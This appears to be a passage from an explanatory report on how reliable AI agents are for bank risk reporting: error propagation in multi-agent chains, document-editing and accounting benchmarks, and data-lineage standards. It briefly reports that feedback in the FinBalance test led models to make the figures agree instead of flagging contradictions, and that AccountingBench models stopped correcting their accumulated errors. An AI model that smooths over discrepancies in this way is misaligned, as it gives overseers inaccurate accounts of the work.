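| GPT-4o, AGIEval | 43.7% | 59.5% | 77.2% |
| GPT-4o, PythonIO | 69.3% | 89.0% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4o, LogiQA | 67.5% | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, AGIEval | 58.2% | 86.6% | 89.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, PythonIO | 53.5% | 96.1% | 97.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, LogiQA | 79.5% | 78.0% | 79.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, AGIEval | 92.4% | 92.6% | 93.5% |
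| Gemini 2.5 Pro, PythonIO | 99.2% | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, LogiQA | 84.5% | 84.8% | 85.2% |

The difference between the first two columns probably comes from different instructions or a different way of reading the model's answer. It cannot come from teamwork, because no other agent has acted yet. The later stages added about 18 points for GPT-4o on AGIEval and roughly 3 points or less everywhere else. They never reduced accuracy, but they had little effect on a model that was already doing well.

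In Barrak's results, Claude Sonnet 4 as an executor turned a wrong answer into a right one on 10.0% of all questions and a right answer into a wrong one on 0.25%. These percentages match the 789 questions in AGIEval alone. They need converting because the repair rate in the formula for error build-up is a share of the wrong answers an agent receives. If each planner made errors equally often in all its chains, about 161 of the 789 answers that reached Claude were wrong. Claude repaired 79 of these, or about half, and spoiled 2 of the roughly 628 correct ones, or 0.3%.

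Other models repaired much less in the same role. By the same calculation, Gemini repaired about 14% of the wrong answers it received and GPT-4o about 8%. GPT-4o also turned nearly 2% of the correct answers it received into wrong ones. The comparison somewhat understates Gemini's ability to repair errors, because it more often worked after a strong planner and so received harder mistakes. Still, the rates differ enough that a bank can't assume the same one for every agent.

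These rates are also likely higher than in a bank's pipeline, because Barrak's executor could solve the whole question again, while agent 3 in the bank example sees only agent 2's table.

### Following a changed input through a workflow

In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried to use each agent's behaviour to predict how far an error will travel. Their method, REPA, runs the same workflow twice, once normally and once with an altered input. A language model scores how much each agent's input and output differ between the two runs, from 0 (no difference) to 1 (the maximum). From many such pairs of runs, they estimate how changes in the source and in earlier outputs alter what each agent receives, and how strongly that agent's own output changes in response.

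Take an invented chain of two agents, one that extracts loan terms from a contract and one that writes the report. An alteration to the contract changes the extractor's input by 0.5. If the extractor passes on 0.8 of any change, its output changes by 0.4. The writer also receives other material, so suppose that only half of this change carries over into its input, which makes 0.2. If the writer passes on 0.9 of that, the report changes by 0.18. The whole calculation is a multiplication along the path:

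0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.18

Now suppose the writer also reads the altered contract, and 0.6 of the alteration reaches its input directly. This adds 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 to the 0.2 from the extractor, so the writer's input changes by 0.5 and the report by 0.45, two and a half times as much as before. When an error can reach the report by several paths, the method adds their contributions.

The full version tracks four kinds of change at once: factual errors, invented content, unfaithfulness to the source and irrelevance. Each multiplier becomes a table of numbers, so the method can represent a factual error in the input leading to, for example, irrelevant text in the output. It also treats each round of feedback between agents as a separate step.

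Yu and colleagues tested the predictions on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. They used three Qwen models and six workflows, including a sequence, a debate and a vote. The method ranked conditions well by how strongly errors affected the output, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.85, compared with 0.36 to 0.58 for a method that ignored the intermediate steps. It was only slightly better at predicting the size of the effect, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24, compared with 0.25 to 0.26. The model that scored the changes was given information about the planted errors and instructed not to use it as evidence. That information may still have influenced the scores.

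The method would be of limited use for the bank example. It predicts no change in the output when the input doesn't change, so it can't represent an error that an agent makes by itself, like the skipped conversion. It also assumes that changing the input changes the output proportionally, which isn't true of a statement about a legal limit. Moving the group total from €200m to €240m leaves "within the limit" unchanged, while moving it from €249m to €251m reverses the conclusion.

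The accuracy results do not depend on the method. Yu and colleagues planted factual errors either in the input shared by all the agents or in the input of one agent. A shared error lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, averaged over the six workflows. An error in one agent's input lowered it by about 2 to 4 points.

The effect of a shared error also depended on the workflow. With the oldest of the three models, it reduced accuracy from 38% to 8% in a mesh, where the agents are densely connected, but only from 34% to 28% in a workflow with feedback. If every agent has read the same false statement, their agreement is no evidence that it is true. The bank would have this problem if all its agents used an ownership table that listed the third subsidiary as an independent company.

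### Why the results differ

The studies gave their agents very different opportunities to correct an error. The table also includes Singh and Pawar's less encouraging experiment with planted errors.

| Study | What later agents could see | Who checked | Type of error | What the study scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, central coordination | Their own searches and tools | An orchestrator | Natural | Tasks solved, factual errors |
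| Jamshidi and colleagues | The prompt and all earlier answers | Each later agent, by rewriting | Natural | Support for each claim, accuracy |
| Barrak | The question and all earlier answers | A critic | Natural | Multiple-choice answers |
| Yu and colleagues | Earlier outputs and, in some positions, the shared input | Depended on the workflow | Planted, shared or localised | Final answers |
| Singh and Pawar | Mainly the previous agent's output | A reviewer without the filings | Planted after the first stage | Whether a search found the error |

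Access to the source probably explains most of the disagreement, as the experiment by Bu and colleagues also suggests. The agents in the more encouraging studies could work out an answer again or look it up, while Singh and Pawar's later agents could not. Jamshidi and colleagues' agents could also draw on what they had learned in training, which would not cover a private loan.

Adding an agent does not necessarily add a check. Checking helped when the checker had something to compare. Kim and colleagues' orchestrator could compare findings that several agents had gathered from different sources, but Singh and Pawar's Reviewer had only the text it was reviewing.

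The same agents can also look better or worse depending on the score. Jamshidi and colleagues' three-agent chains improved on unsupported claims but got slightly worse on accuracy. Kim and colleagues' coordinated teams made fewer factual errors without solving more tasks. For a bank, the most relevant score would be how often a report contains a material error, and none of these studies measured that.

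### Which conditions a reporting pipeline meets

The four-agent pipeline in the bank example has few of the features that helped. Agents 3 and 4 never see the contracts, and no agent has the job of checking another's work. The skipped conversion is a localised error because it enters only at agent 2. Localised errors caused small losses in Yu and colleagues' experiment, but that result may be falsely reassuring here. In a vote or debate, other agents still have the correct input and can outweigh the one that was misled. In the bank's chain, everything after agent 2 depends on one table, so the error is effectively a shared one for agents 3 and 4.

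A fifth agent that only rewrites agent 4's paragraph would probably not help, but one that received the contracts and agent 2's table could catch the mistake. The bank may not need to send the contracts to every agent. When Yu and colleagues gave retrieved documents to one selected agent, accuracy rose by an average of 19 points and token use rose by 16%. Giving the documents to every agent used far more tokens and was about as accurate on two of the three models, but clearly more accurate on the third.

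Parts of the bank's work also resemble the Finance-Agent questions, which teams of agents handled well. Three agents could each read one subsidiary's contracts, since none needs the others' results. An orchestrator could then check that all three loans have an amount, a currency and a parent company. The conversion, addition and division have to run in a fixed order and are better left to ordinary code.

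Barrak estimates that the structured chains also cost two to three times as much as simple single-model baselines and took roughly eight to ten times as long. A bank can usually wait another 20 seconds for a monthly report, so the delay matters less than it would in customer service. It may do better to spend the money on a check against the source than on another round of rewriting.

### Newer and stronger models

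All of these results come from models older or smaller than the best ones available in late 2026. Stronger models make fewer mistakes, which leaves less for other agents to repair. Barrak's chains of three Gemini agents gained at most about one point over a single Gemini agent. Kim and colleagues similarly conclude that adding agents brings little or no benefit once a single agent solves more than about 45% of the tasks. Their statistical support for that threshold is limited, because the term for diminishing returns was significant at first (p = 0.004) but not after they accounted for correlation between results on the same benchmark (p = 0.105).

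They also tried three newer models on the web-browsing benchmark.

| Model | Single agent | Independent agents | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 35% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36% | 40% | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34% | 36% | 48% |

The strongest single agent gained the least from working in a team, as predicted. But independent agents did worse than a single agent with GPT-5.2 and not with the other models, so the ranking of designs can change from one model to another. A bank that replaces the model in its pipeline would need to measure repair and harm again.

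Greater capability protects an agent less against wrong inputs than against its own mistakes. The largest model that Yu and colleagues tested, with 122 billion parameters, was the most accurate in every workflow before they planted errors, but a shared error still lowered its accuracy by 21 to 33 points. A stronger model as agent 2 would probably miss fewer conversions, but a stronger agent 3 would still depend on agent 2's table.

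## How reliable are AI models at long accounting and document work?

The bank's four agents go back to the loan contracts for every report, but some of the files they rely on last for years. People keep the same table matching each subsidiary to its parent from month to month, adding borrowers, updating names and changing the format. If agents take over that work, a row that one of them damages in March will still be wrong in June unless somebody notices.

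In April 2026, Microsoft researchers Laban, Schnabel and Neville gave models real documents and a series of editing instructions, then measured how much of the content survived (*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*). Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 kinds of work, including accounting, Python programming, crystallography and music notation.

### Splitting a ledger and merging it again

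Checking an edited document usually requires an expert to decide what the correct result should look like. Laban and colleagues avoided this by writing their instructions in pairs, with the second undoing the first. In one example, the model splits the ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit, into separate files by expense category. Then, in a new session, it merges the files back together in date order. A perfect model would reproduce the original ledger, so any difference in content is damage the model caused.

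Each pair of instructions is a round trip of two interactions. A full run has ten round trips, each starting from the document the previous one produced. The model receives the current document and the new instruction, but not the original document or earlier instructions. The documents are 2,000 to 5,000 tokens long, or a few pages. The model also receives 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related material that it doesn't need, such as the organisation's expense policy.

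A separate program for each kind of document compares the content before and after. In a recipe, changing 200g of butter to 0.2kg doesn't lower the score, but changing it to 800g lowers it a lot. General-purpose comparisons worked less well. When GPT-5.4 compared two documents of about the same length, its similarity ratings explained less than a quarter of the variation in the programs' scores.

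A high score means that the content survived, but the model may not have sorted it correctly. If a model puts a hotel bill in the food file but leaves the entry unchanged, the merge still restores the ledger and the score is perfect. In the bank example, the equivalent error would be listing the third subsidiary under the wrong parent, which is enough to hide the breach.

### What 19 models kept

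All 19 models had lost content by the end of the run, half of it on average. The three best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, lost about 25% on average. The last column of the table shows how much each model would have kept if it had lost the same share in every round trip as in the first.

| Model | Kept after 1 round trip | Kept after 10 round trips | Expected from steady compounding |
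|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 73.1% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% | 56% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 64.1% | 39% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 48.3% | 41% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 14.7% | Under 1% |

GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after one round trip, but Kimi finished 16 points ahead, so a short test would not have shown the difference between them.

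Results depended heavily on the type of document. Seventeen of the 19 models handled Python code without loss, but Python was the only domain where most models kept at least 98% of the content, the level that Laban and colleagues consider good enough for delegated work. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached that level in 11 of the 52 domains. Earnings statements were among the weaker domains. Models generally did better with repetitive, highly structured files than with ordinary prose, so they may handle loan tables somewhat better than the commentary around them.

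Splitting and merging was also one of the harder operations, along with classification. Both require the model to keep track of the whole document, while reformatting a date requires it to look at only one line. The effect was small, though, and Laban and colleagues measured it with only one model, GPT-5.2.

### Most of the damage came from a few large failures

Average scores fall gradually, but in an individual run a model might get through several round trips almost perfectly and then lose 10 to 30 points or more in a single one. Laban and colleagues call a drop of at least 10 points a critical failure. These failures accounted for 81% to 97% of all the damage, depending on the model.

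Gemini 3.1 Pro had at least one critical failure in 38% of its runs. These failures caused an average loss of 19 points across all runs, or about 50 points per affected run. The other runs had only smaller losses. Errors in the SEC filings were similarly clustered, with about a third of the documents containing all of them. A bank that checked a few of an agent's files could easily have missed the ones that lost half their content.

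Stronger models also make errors that are harder to notice. Among the weakest models, 70% to 73% of the damage was missing content, which a person might notice because the file gets shorter. For the two Claude models, only 22% to 27% of the damage was missing content, and the rest was content that was still there but wrong. Counting the rows in the ownership table would reveal a deleted subsidiary, but not one that now has the wrong parent.

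### Why the losses slowed down

All 19 models kept more than steady compounding predicts. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the p^n rule gives 0.968^10, or 72%, but the model kept 80.9%. Critical failures were also less frequent than the rule predicts. Gemini had one in 6.5% of first round trips. At that rate, 49% of runs would have had at least one by the end, but 38% did.

The models may have repaired a little of the earlier damage. Gemini's losses in individual round trips add up to 22.2 points per run, but it finished only 19.1 points down, so its score must sometimes have risen. But some of those rises could simply mean that a later edit restored a format the scoring program could read. A model that never sees the original cannot recover an entry that has disappeared completely.

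Repetition probably explains more of the slowdown. Most documents had fewer than ten pairs of instructions, so the later round trips reused earlier pairs. To test the effect, Laban and colleagues had four models repeat a single pair ten times. GPT-5.4 kept 87% of the content, compared with 67% when it worked through different pairs on the same documents. New kinds of edit cause most of the loss, so the losses in the main test would probably have been larger with ten different pairs for every document.

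Averaging over different documents has a similar effect. Suppose a model never damages half of its documents and keeps 93.6% of the content in the other half in each round trip. The average after the first round trip is 96.8%, the same as Gemini's. After ten, the average is 76%, instead of the 72% it would be if every document lost 3.2% of its remaining content each time. No document has recovered, and the vulnerable half are down to 52% of their content.

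The comparison therefore shows that one round trip is a poor predictor of ten, but not that a long series of edits becomes safe. When Laban and colleagues extended the test to 100 interactions, losses continued more slowly, and GPT-5.4 ended at 58.7%.

### Tools, longer files and irrelevant documents

In the main test, models had to write out the whole edited document, which gives them many chances to change something by accident. Laban and colleagues also gave four OpenAI models basic tools for reading files, writing files and running code. All four did worse with the tools, by 6 points on average, even though a program can move a ledger entry without retyping it. GPT-5.4, the strongest of the four, fell from 71.5% to 68.3%.

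One reason is that the models often didn't use code, the most useful tool. GPT-4.1 relied on code alone for 10% of its edits and GPT-5.4 for 45%. Otherwise, they mostly wrote the files out themselves. Using tools also required them to read two to five times as much text. The benchmark deliberately excludes tasks that a short program could do completely, such as sorting a spreadsheet, so we can infer little from the result about agent 2's currency conversion, which a short program can do.

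Longer documents lost a larger share of their content. In a test on five kinds of document, including ledgers, GPT-5.4 kept 91.4% of the content in files of about 1,000 tokens after 20 interactions, but only 59.9% in files of about 10,000 tokens. After a single round trip, the difference was 7 points. A large bank's ownership table would be far longer than 10,000 tokens, so an agent shouldn't rewrite the whole table to change one row.

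Irrelevant documents also lowered scores. Without them, GPT-5.4 would have finished at 77.8% instead of 71.5%. The effect was again tiny at first, at 0.4 points after one round trip, so a quick trial is unlikely to reveal the harm from giving an agent every file that might be useful.

On *DocOps* (July 2026), a benchmark on editing documents in their original file formats, agents similarly did substantially worse when a task required them to keep track of changes over many steps or to preserve a file's structure.

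### A stress test without checks

Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, published to clarify the research after the paper attracted attention, describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test. The test measures whether content survives when nobody checks the work between steps, not whether users get what they need. According to the clarification, the test's basic tools should not be treated as representative of commercial systems, which can add checks, specialised software and human review. The clarification repeats the main finding that strong models lost roughly 19% to 34% of content over 20 interactions, but less than 1% in Python.

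This is a reasonable limit on what the test shows, because no competent bank would let an agent rewrite a ledger 20 times without comparing totals. But Microsoft, which sells AI systems of this kind, gives no figures for how much the extra safeguards help. The 25% is best read as an estimate of what happens to a file that nobody checks. The ECB's complaints about undocumented spreadsheets suggest that banks have such files.

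### A year of bookkeeping

AccountingBench, a test by the accounting software vendor Penrose, is closer to what a finance department does. It used a year of financial data from a real software company with revenue in the millions. Models had to close the books each month, which means recording the transactions, reconciling them and settling the balances. Penrose compared their results with those of a certified public accountant.

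Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* (2025) quotes Penrose as saying that the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountant's after the first month. Later they were more than 15% off, or about half a million dollars.

Bookkeeping is particularly prone to accumulating errors because each month's closing balance is the next month's opening balance. But the errors grew faster than simple accumulation would explain. If a model added a 1% error every month, always in the same direction, the balances would be about 13% off after a year. The actual error was usually below 1% in the first month and above 15% at the end.

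The models' behaviour partly explains the difference. They sometimes recorded transactions before understanding the source data, then had trouble undoing the entries. Once errors had built up and the accounts no longer made sense, the models stopped trying to correct the errors, which led to more. A human bookkeeper who couldn't reconcile an account would normally ask someone before closing the month.

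AccountingBench covered one company and models from 2025, and Penrose has a commercial interest in showing that general-purpose models can't do accounting by themselves. The results also don't apply to accountants who use AI as an assistant. Public Accountant describes a study from Stanford and MIT in which firms with AI bookkeeping tools closed their accounts 7.5 days sooner on average and recorded more detail, with no loss of quality.

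### Right entries, wrong balance sheet

*FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, June 2026), a more open test, shows where the work goes wrong within a single accounting period. It gave six models invoices, bank statements, contracts and other documents from invented businesses. The models had to write the journal entries, cite the documents behind each entry and produce the final balance sheet. The best model got the whole balance sheet right in 46% of cases.

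The researchers then used ordinary code to calculate a new balance sheet from each model's journal entries. DeepSeek Chat's own balance sheets were right in 6.7% of cases, but those calculated from its entries were right in 47.3%. Three other models had gaps of 26 to 31 percentage points. The gaps come from cases where the models recorded the right amounts in the right accounts but added them up wrongly. A bank can avoid these errors by leaving the addition to code.

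Citation errors were harder to fix. In a smaller test with Gemini 3 Flash, 52% of the entries with the correct account and amount cited the wrong documents. Stronger instructions about citing sources lowered this by only 1.4 percentage points. Anyone tracing one of these entries to its source would find an invoice that didn't support it, even though the amount was correct.

Tumpati and colleagues also tried telling models where their balance sheets disagreed with their own entries. For example, they might tell a model that it had reported current assets of $48,500 but its entries implied $51,300. Given one chance to revise, three models raised their share of correct balance sheets by 30 to 33 points.

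But the same feedback made smaller models worse at recognising accounts that could not be reconciled. About a third of the cases in the full benchmark contained a deliberate contradiction, such as two documents with different closing balances, and the right response was to report the problem and produce no balance sheet. With feedback, detection of these contradictions fell by 13 to 52 points. A plausible explanation is that telling a model about a discrepancy encourages it to make the figures agree, even when the discrepancy is the most important thing to report.

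Tests by the software vendor DualEntry show a similar gap between single entries and the complete job. ERP News reported in April 2026 that models scored above 90% on classifying transactions and writing journal entries, but did much worse on the month-end close. In DualEntry's *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting* (2026), no model scored above 85% overall.

Models have improved quickly at classifying transactions, the simpler part of the work. In 2025, Digits, another accounting vendor, found that no general-purpose model classified more than 70% of real transactions correctly. By 2026, Digits was asking what would set its product apart if leading models could classify transactions as accurately as people. This concession is more credible than most vendor claims because it weakens the company's sales pitch.

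### Do mistakes cause more mistakes?

An early error can lead to later ones in at least two ways. It can stay in the file, so every later step works from bad data. The model's own mistakes earlier in the conversation can also increase its chance of making new ones.

DELEGATE-52 tests only the first, because every edit is a new session. Damage from earlier edits sometimes made the next instruction impossible. For instance, a model can't merge files by date if an earlier edit removed the dates. Laban and colleagues examined edits where scores had fallen below 20% and found that about 8% were impossible for this reason.

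The running-total experiment by Sinha and colleagues found that a model's past mistakes make new ones more likely. The researchers suggest this happens because models are trained to predict the most likely continuation of a text, so a history full of errors may lead to another error. When they replaced the history with a completely correct one, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, so a long conversation reduces accuracy even without mistakes in it.

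Reasoning before answering removed the effect of past mistakes and also made much longer calculations possible. In September 2025, DeepSeek-V3 without reasoning could not complete four steps in one turn, while GPT-5 with reasoning completed more than 2,100. The next best model, Claude Sonnet 4, completed 432.

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), a follow-up from October, reports that adding extra blocks of text to the conversation hurt the model's running count far more than its work on individual items. An agent reading 500 loan contracts might similarly extract the data from each one correctly but lose track of which ones it had done. Ordinary code can keep track of that instead.

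Errors in AccountingBench probably affected later work in both ways. The wrong entries stayed in the books, and the models had to keep working with the confusion they had created. Newer reasoning models should be less affected by their own history, but they can still start from a wrong opening balance.

### Scores from newer models

The DELEGATE-52 paper and the AccountingBench results predate GPT-6, the Claude Fable 5 series and Gemini 4. The best recent evidence on these models comes from shorter tasks. Vals AI, a company that tests models on private questions, maintains a newer version of the Finance-Agent benchmark. Kim and colleagues' single agents averaged 34.9% on the earlier version. Vals AI's *Finance Agent Leaderboard and Methodology* gives scores as of 19 November 2026, and its *Vals Index* adds results for building financial models in Excel and answering corporate tax questions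 as of 25 November.

| Model | Finance Agent v2.1 | Excel models | Tax questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 69.5% | 77.4% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 68.6% | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 60.7% | 76.0% | 24.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.4% | 72.7% | 20.7% |

Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score of any model on the Finance Agent benchmark. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked 27th, behind several models that run at a small fraction of its cost, so a bank can't rely on general reputation to choose a model for this work.

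Some of these scores may include credit for partly correct answers. In June 2026, the best model on the previous version of the test, Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2*, scored 57.9% with partial credit, but no model reached 46% when the whole answer had to be right. The stricter score is the relevant one for a figure in a risk report.

Results on everyday office work are no better. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models in November on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

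None of these scores shows what would happen to a ledger after a year. A Finance Agent question takes Claude Fable 5.2 about three and a half minutes, and the benchmark does not include maintaining a set of books from one month to the next. OpenAI's models improved on DELEGATE-52 from 14.7% (GPT-4o, November 2024 version) to 71.5% (GPT-5.4, March 2026 version). The latest models therefore probably damage files less than the ones in the paper did, but a bank would have to run a long test on its own files to find out how much less.

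## What must a lineage record contain when language models do the work?

Someone who doubts the 24.0% in the bank's report has to trace it back to the contracts. If a language model performed one of the steps, the record of that step should contain the exact input, the instructions, the model version, the reply and any code that ran. Even that record will not show which parts of the input the model used. A database query, however, specifies how each result depends on the data, so database researchers can define lineage exactly. Their definitions show what a bank loses when a model replaces a query.

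### Where, why and how

*Why and Where* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2001) distinguished two kinds of provenance for a query result. Where-provenance is the source location from which the query extracted a value. Why-provenance is the source data that influenced whether the result exists. *Provenance Semirings* (Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen, 2007) added how-provenance, which describes how the query combined its sources.

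Where-provenance covers only copied values, as Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan (2009) explain in their survey *Provenance in Databases*. In the bank example, agent 1 copies €90m from the first contract, so the where-provenance of that figure is the amount in the contract. The group total of €255m is calculated, so it has no where-provenance. If a report linked each figure only to the place it was copied from, readers couldn't trace a calculated figure back to its inputs.

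Why-provenance lists the sets of records that would each be enough to produce the result. Suppose a share register and the parent's annual report each show that the third subsidiary belongs to the group. The third loan then counts towards the total if the bank has the loan record and either document. Why-provenance lists two sets, one with the register and one with the annual report. A plain list of all three records would not show that the bank needs only one of the documents.

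How-provenance expresses the same thing algebraically. Multiplication joins sources that the query needs together, and addition joins alternatives. If L is the loan record, S the share register and A the annual report, the third loan's place in the group has the provenance L × (S + A). If the bank finds the annual report unreliable, it sets A to 0. That leaves L × S, so the loan still counts as part of the group.

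Green and colleagues give an example of two query results that have the same list of contributing records, r and s. The query could produce the first result from r alone and the second from s alone. If r turns out to be wrong, the first result loses all its support, while the second keeps some.

### The group total as an expression

Totals need a further step. A total changes whenever a record drops out, so a database that labels only whole rows would need a separate row for every possible combination of records. Three loans give eight combinations, and 100 loans give more than 10^30. Amsterdamer, Deutch and Tannen (2011), in *Provenance for Aggregate Queries*, solved this by attaching the labels to the amounts inside the total. In their notation, the correct group total in millions of euros is

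L1⊗90 + (L2·X)⊗115 + L3⊗50

L1, L2 and L3 are the three loan records and X is the exchange rate. The symbol ⊗ ties an amount to the records it depends on. Setting every label to 1 gives 255. Setting L3 to 0 gives 205, which is the total the bank would report if agent 1 missed the third contract. For simplicity, the expression leaves out the ownership records.

| | Correct run | Agent 2 skips the conversion |
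|---|---|---|
| Where-provenance of the second loan's euro amount | None, because agent 2 calculated it | The amount in the second contract |
| Why-provenance of the total | Three loans and the exchange rate | Three loans |
| How-provenance of the total | L1⊗90 + (L2·X)⊗115 + L3⊗50 | L1⊗90 + L2⊗100 + L3⊗50 |

The faulty expression includes a sterling loan but no exchange rate. A program could notice this without knowing what the total should be.

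The expression shows what happens when a record disappears, but not what happens when its value changes. If the pound falls to €1.10, the 115 is out of date, and the expression doesn't include the calculation needed to update it. A useful record also keeps the arithmetic, 100 × 1.15, so that anyone can replace the rate and get the new total of €250m.

Agent 4's statement about the limit is a comparison that tests whether the total is at most €250m. Amsterdamer and colleagues store such a comparison unevaluated until someone assigns values to the labels. The total is over the limit with all three loans included, but removing any one of them brings it under. *Provenance of HAVING Queries in Semirings with Monus* (2026) shows how to track conditions on totals without adding special comparison symbols to the algebra. The theory therefore covers every calculation in the bank example, provided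 that a query performs it.

### Two standards for recording lineage

Banks need a common format to join records from many systems. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, published a general one in *PROV-DM* (2013). The format has three core types. An entity is a thing, such as a contract or a table. An activity is something that happens over a period of time, such as a currency conversion. An agent is whoever or whatever is responsible, such as a person, an organisation or a program.

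The standard defines how entities, activities and agents relate. An activity uses entities and generates new ones, and an entity can derive from another entity. An agent can also act on behalf of another agent, which keeps some of the responsibility. In the bank example, agent 2 would act on behalf of the risk department. The standard treats a plan, such as the agent's instructions, as an entity with its own history, because plans change.

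OpenLineage is a more specialised format for data pipelines, and its *Object Model* describes jobs, runs and datasets. The monthly currency conversion is a job, April's conversion is a run, and the tables it reads and writes are datasets. The software doing the work sends a message when a run starts and another when it finishes. These messages can include the code version, the query text and the version of each table.

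OpenLineage can also record dependencies between columns and whether each one is direct or indirect. *From Tables to Transformations* (2026), published by the database query engine project Presto, gives the example of a query that adds up orders to get revenue per customer. The revenue depends directly on the price column. It depends indirectly on the customer numbers, which match orders to customers, and on the order status, which the query uses as a filter.

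In the bank example, the group total depends directly on the loan amounts and the exchange rate. It depends indirectly on the parent company's code, because that code determines which loans to add. If agent 2 lists the third subsidiary as an independent company, the total falls by €50m. The mistake is in the column for the parent company's code, which a record of only direct dependencies would leave out.

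### The record for one step

Neither standard was designed around prompts and model responses. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the W3C standard to cover them. Each time an agent runs a tool, the record links that run to any model calls that informed it. For each model call, the record includes the prompt, the response and details of the model, such as its provider and randomness setting.

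The record for agent 2's conversion of the sterling loan might look like this.

| Part of the record | Content | Defined in |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Conversion of the second loan in the April run, with start and end times | W3C PROV |
| Data used | £100m from agent 1's table, and the rate of 1.15 from the rates table | W3C PROV |
| Plan | Version 12 of agent 2's instructions | W3C PROV |
| Prompt | The full text sent to the model | PROV-AGENT |
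| Model call | The model's name, provider and settings | PROV-AGENT |
| Response | The full text of the reply | PROV-AGENT |
| Tool run | Calculator: 100 × 1.15 | PROV-AGENT |
| Data generated | €115m | W3C PROV |
| Responsibility | Agent 2, on behalf of the risk department | W3C PROV |

Souza and colleagues list five questions that such records can answer, including what the complete lineage of a decision is, back to the first input, and where wrong data originated and how it spread. For the bank, answering the second question would mean tracing the €100m back to the contract and forward to the 24.0% and the board's paragraph.

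The paper's example is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where an agent using GPT-4o chooses settings for each layer. Each choice influences the next, so one bad decision can affect the rest of the print. The live link between the sensors and the simulation was still under development, and the evaluation demonstrates the questions on a workflow that imitates the real one. It gives no figures for how often the records led someone to the right cause. The software also recorded only an agent's name and identifier, although the format can store the versions of its model and tools. A bank would need those versions to explain why April's run differed from March's.

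Records like these soon become too numerous to read. *LLM Agents for Interactive Workflow Provenance* (Souza et al., 2025) presents an agent that turns a plain-language question into a database query over the records. The agent adds one more model to the chain, but the person asking can at least inspect the query.

### What a model receives and what it uses

In the correct run, the tool entry shows the multiplication. The faulty run would have no tool entry and its response would contain €100m, but the list of data used would be the same. A lineage record built from agent 2's inputs would therefore include the exchange rate in both runs, although agent 2 applied it in only one.

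According to the W3C standard, use is necessary for derivation but not sufficient. For example, an artist may mix some paint that never reaches the canvas, and the painting does not derive from that paint even though the artist used it. The standard doesn't specify how to tell derivation from mere use. In a database query, anyone can read which columns go into which result. With a language model, every word of the prompt can influence every word of the reply, and reading the prompt doesn't reveal which ones did.

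Assuming that every output depends on every input is safe, but it makes the record much less useful. Suppose agent 2 reads three loans, an exchange rate and an ownership table in one call, and writes three rows. Linking each row to all five inputs gives 15 links. In the correct run, each row depends on its own loan and the ownership table, and the sterling row also depends on the rate, so only seven of those links are real. In an actual portfolio with thousands of loans, almost all the links would be false, and a correction to one contract would mark every figure as possibly wrong.

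Conventional pipelines had a milder form of this problem. OpenLineage's *Lineage Job Facet* gives the example of a job that reads customers and orders and writes a separate summary of each. Treating every input as a source of every output creates four links when only two are real. OpenLineage now lets whoever writes the job record the real links, and under a proposal for the new format, it would replace the older column-level record. However, this requires knowing the real links, and nobody knows them for a model call.

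Smaller calls help. If agent 2 handled each loan in a separate call with the rate and the ownership table, there would be nine links, seven of them real. The first loan could no longer affect the second, because no call would contain both. But the model also could not detect a duplicate loan.

A log of inputs can also leave out a source. If nobody gives agent 2 an exchange rate, it may use one it learned in training. Hohensinner and colleagues point out that a model's parameters do not by default link back to its training data. The record would show the conversion but not where the rate came from, and the rate could be years old.

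### Testing dependence by changing the input

Changing an input and running the step again can show whether the input mattered. If agent 2 uses the exchange rate, raising the rate to 1.30 should change the sterling loan's value to €130m.

Repeating a step with a changed input tests a new run rather than the original. Suppose agent 2 skips the currency conversion in one run out of 20, and April's run was one of those. If the bank investigates April's report by repeating the step with a higher rate, it will get €130m 95% of the time and may conclude that the rate determined April's figure. In this case, the saved reply shows the mistake, because £100m went in and €100m came out. Mistakes in a paragraph of commentary are rarely so obvious.

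The test can also miss an input that did matter. If the currency appears both in the contract and in the file name, removing either one may leave the result unchanged, and the bank might conclude that the model used neither. Why-provenance represents this case with two separate sets of records. To detect it by experiment, the bank would have to remove inputs in combination, and the number of combinations doubles with each additional input. Repeating each test to allow for random variation multiplies the number of runs again. Such tests are therefore more practical for investigating a few important figures than for producing the lineage of a whole report.

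### Links from each claim to its evidence

Prose is also hard to trace because one sentence can merge several sources. Suppose agent 4 writes that lending to the group is 25.5% of Tier 1 capital, above the 25% limit, mainly because of the sterling loan. A single link at the end of the sentence can't show which source supports which part.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Lending is 25.5% of Tier 1 capital | Agent 3's calculation and everything behind it |
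| This is above the limit | The percentage and the rule that sets the limit |
| The sterling loan is the main reason | A comparison that no agent made |

Splitting the sentence shows which part is unsupported. The sterling loan is the largest, but removing any one of the three would bring the total below the limit, so the agent has no good basis for singling it out.

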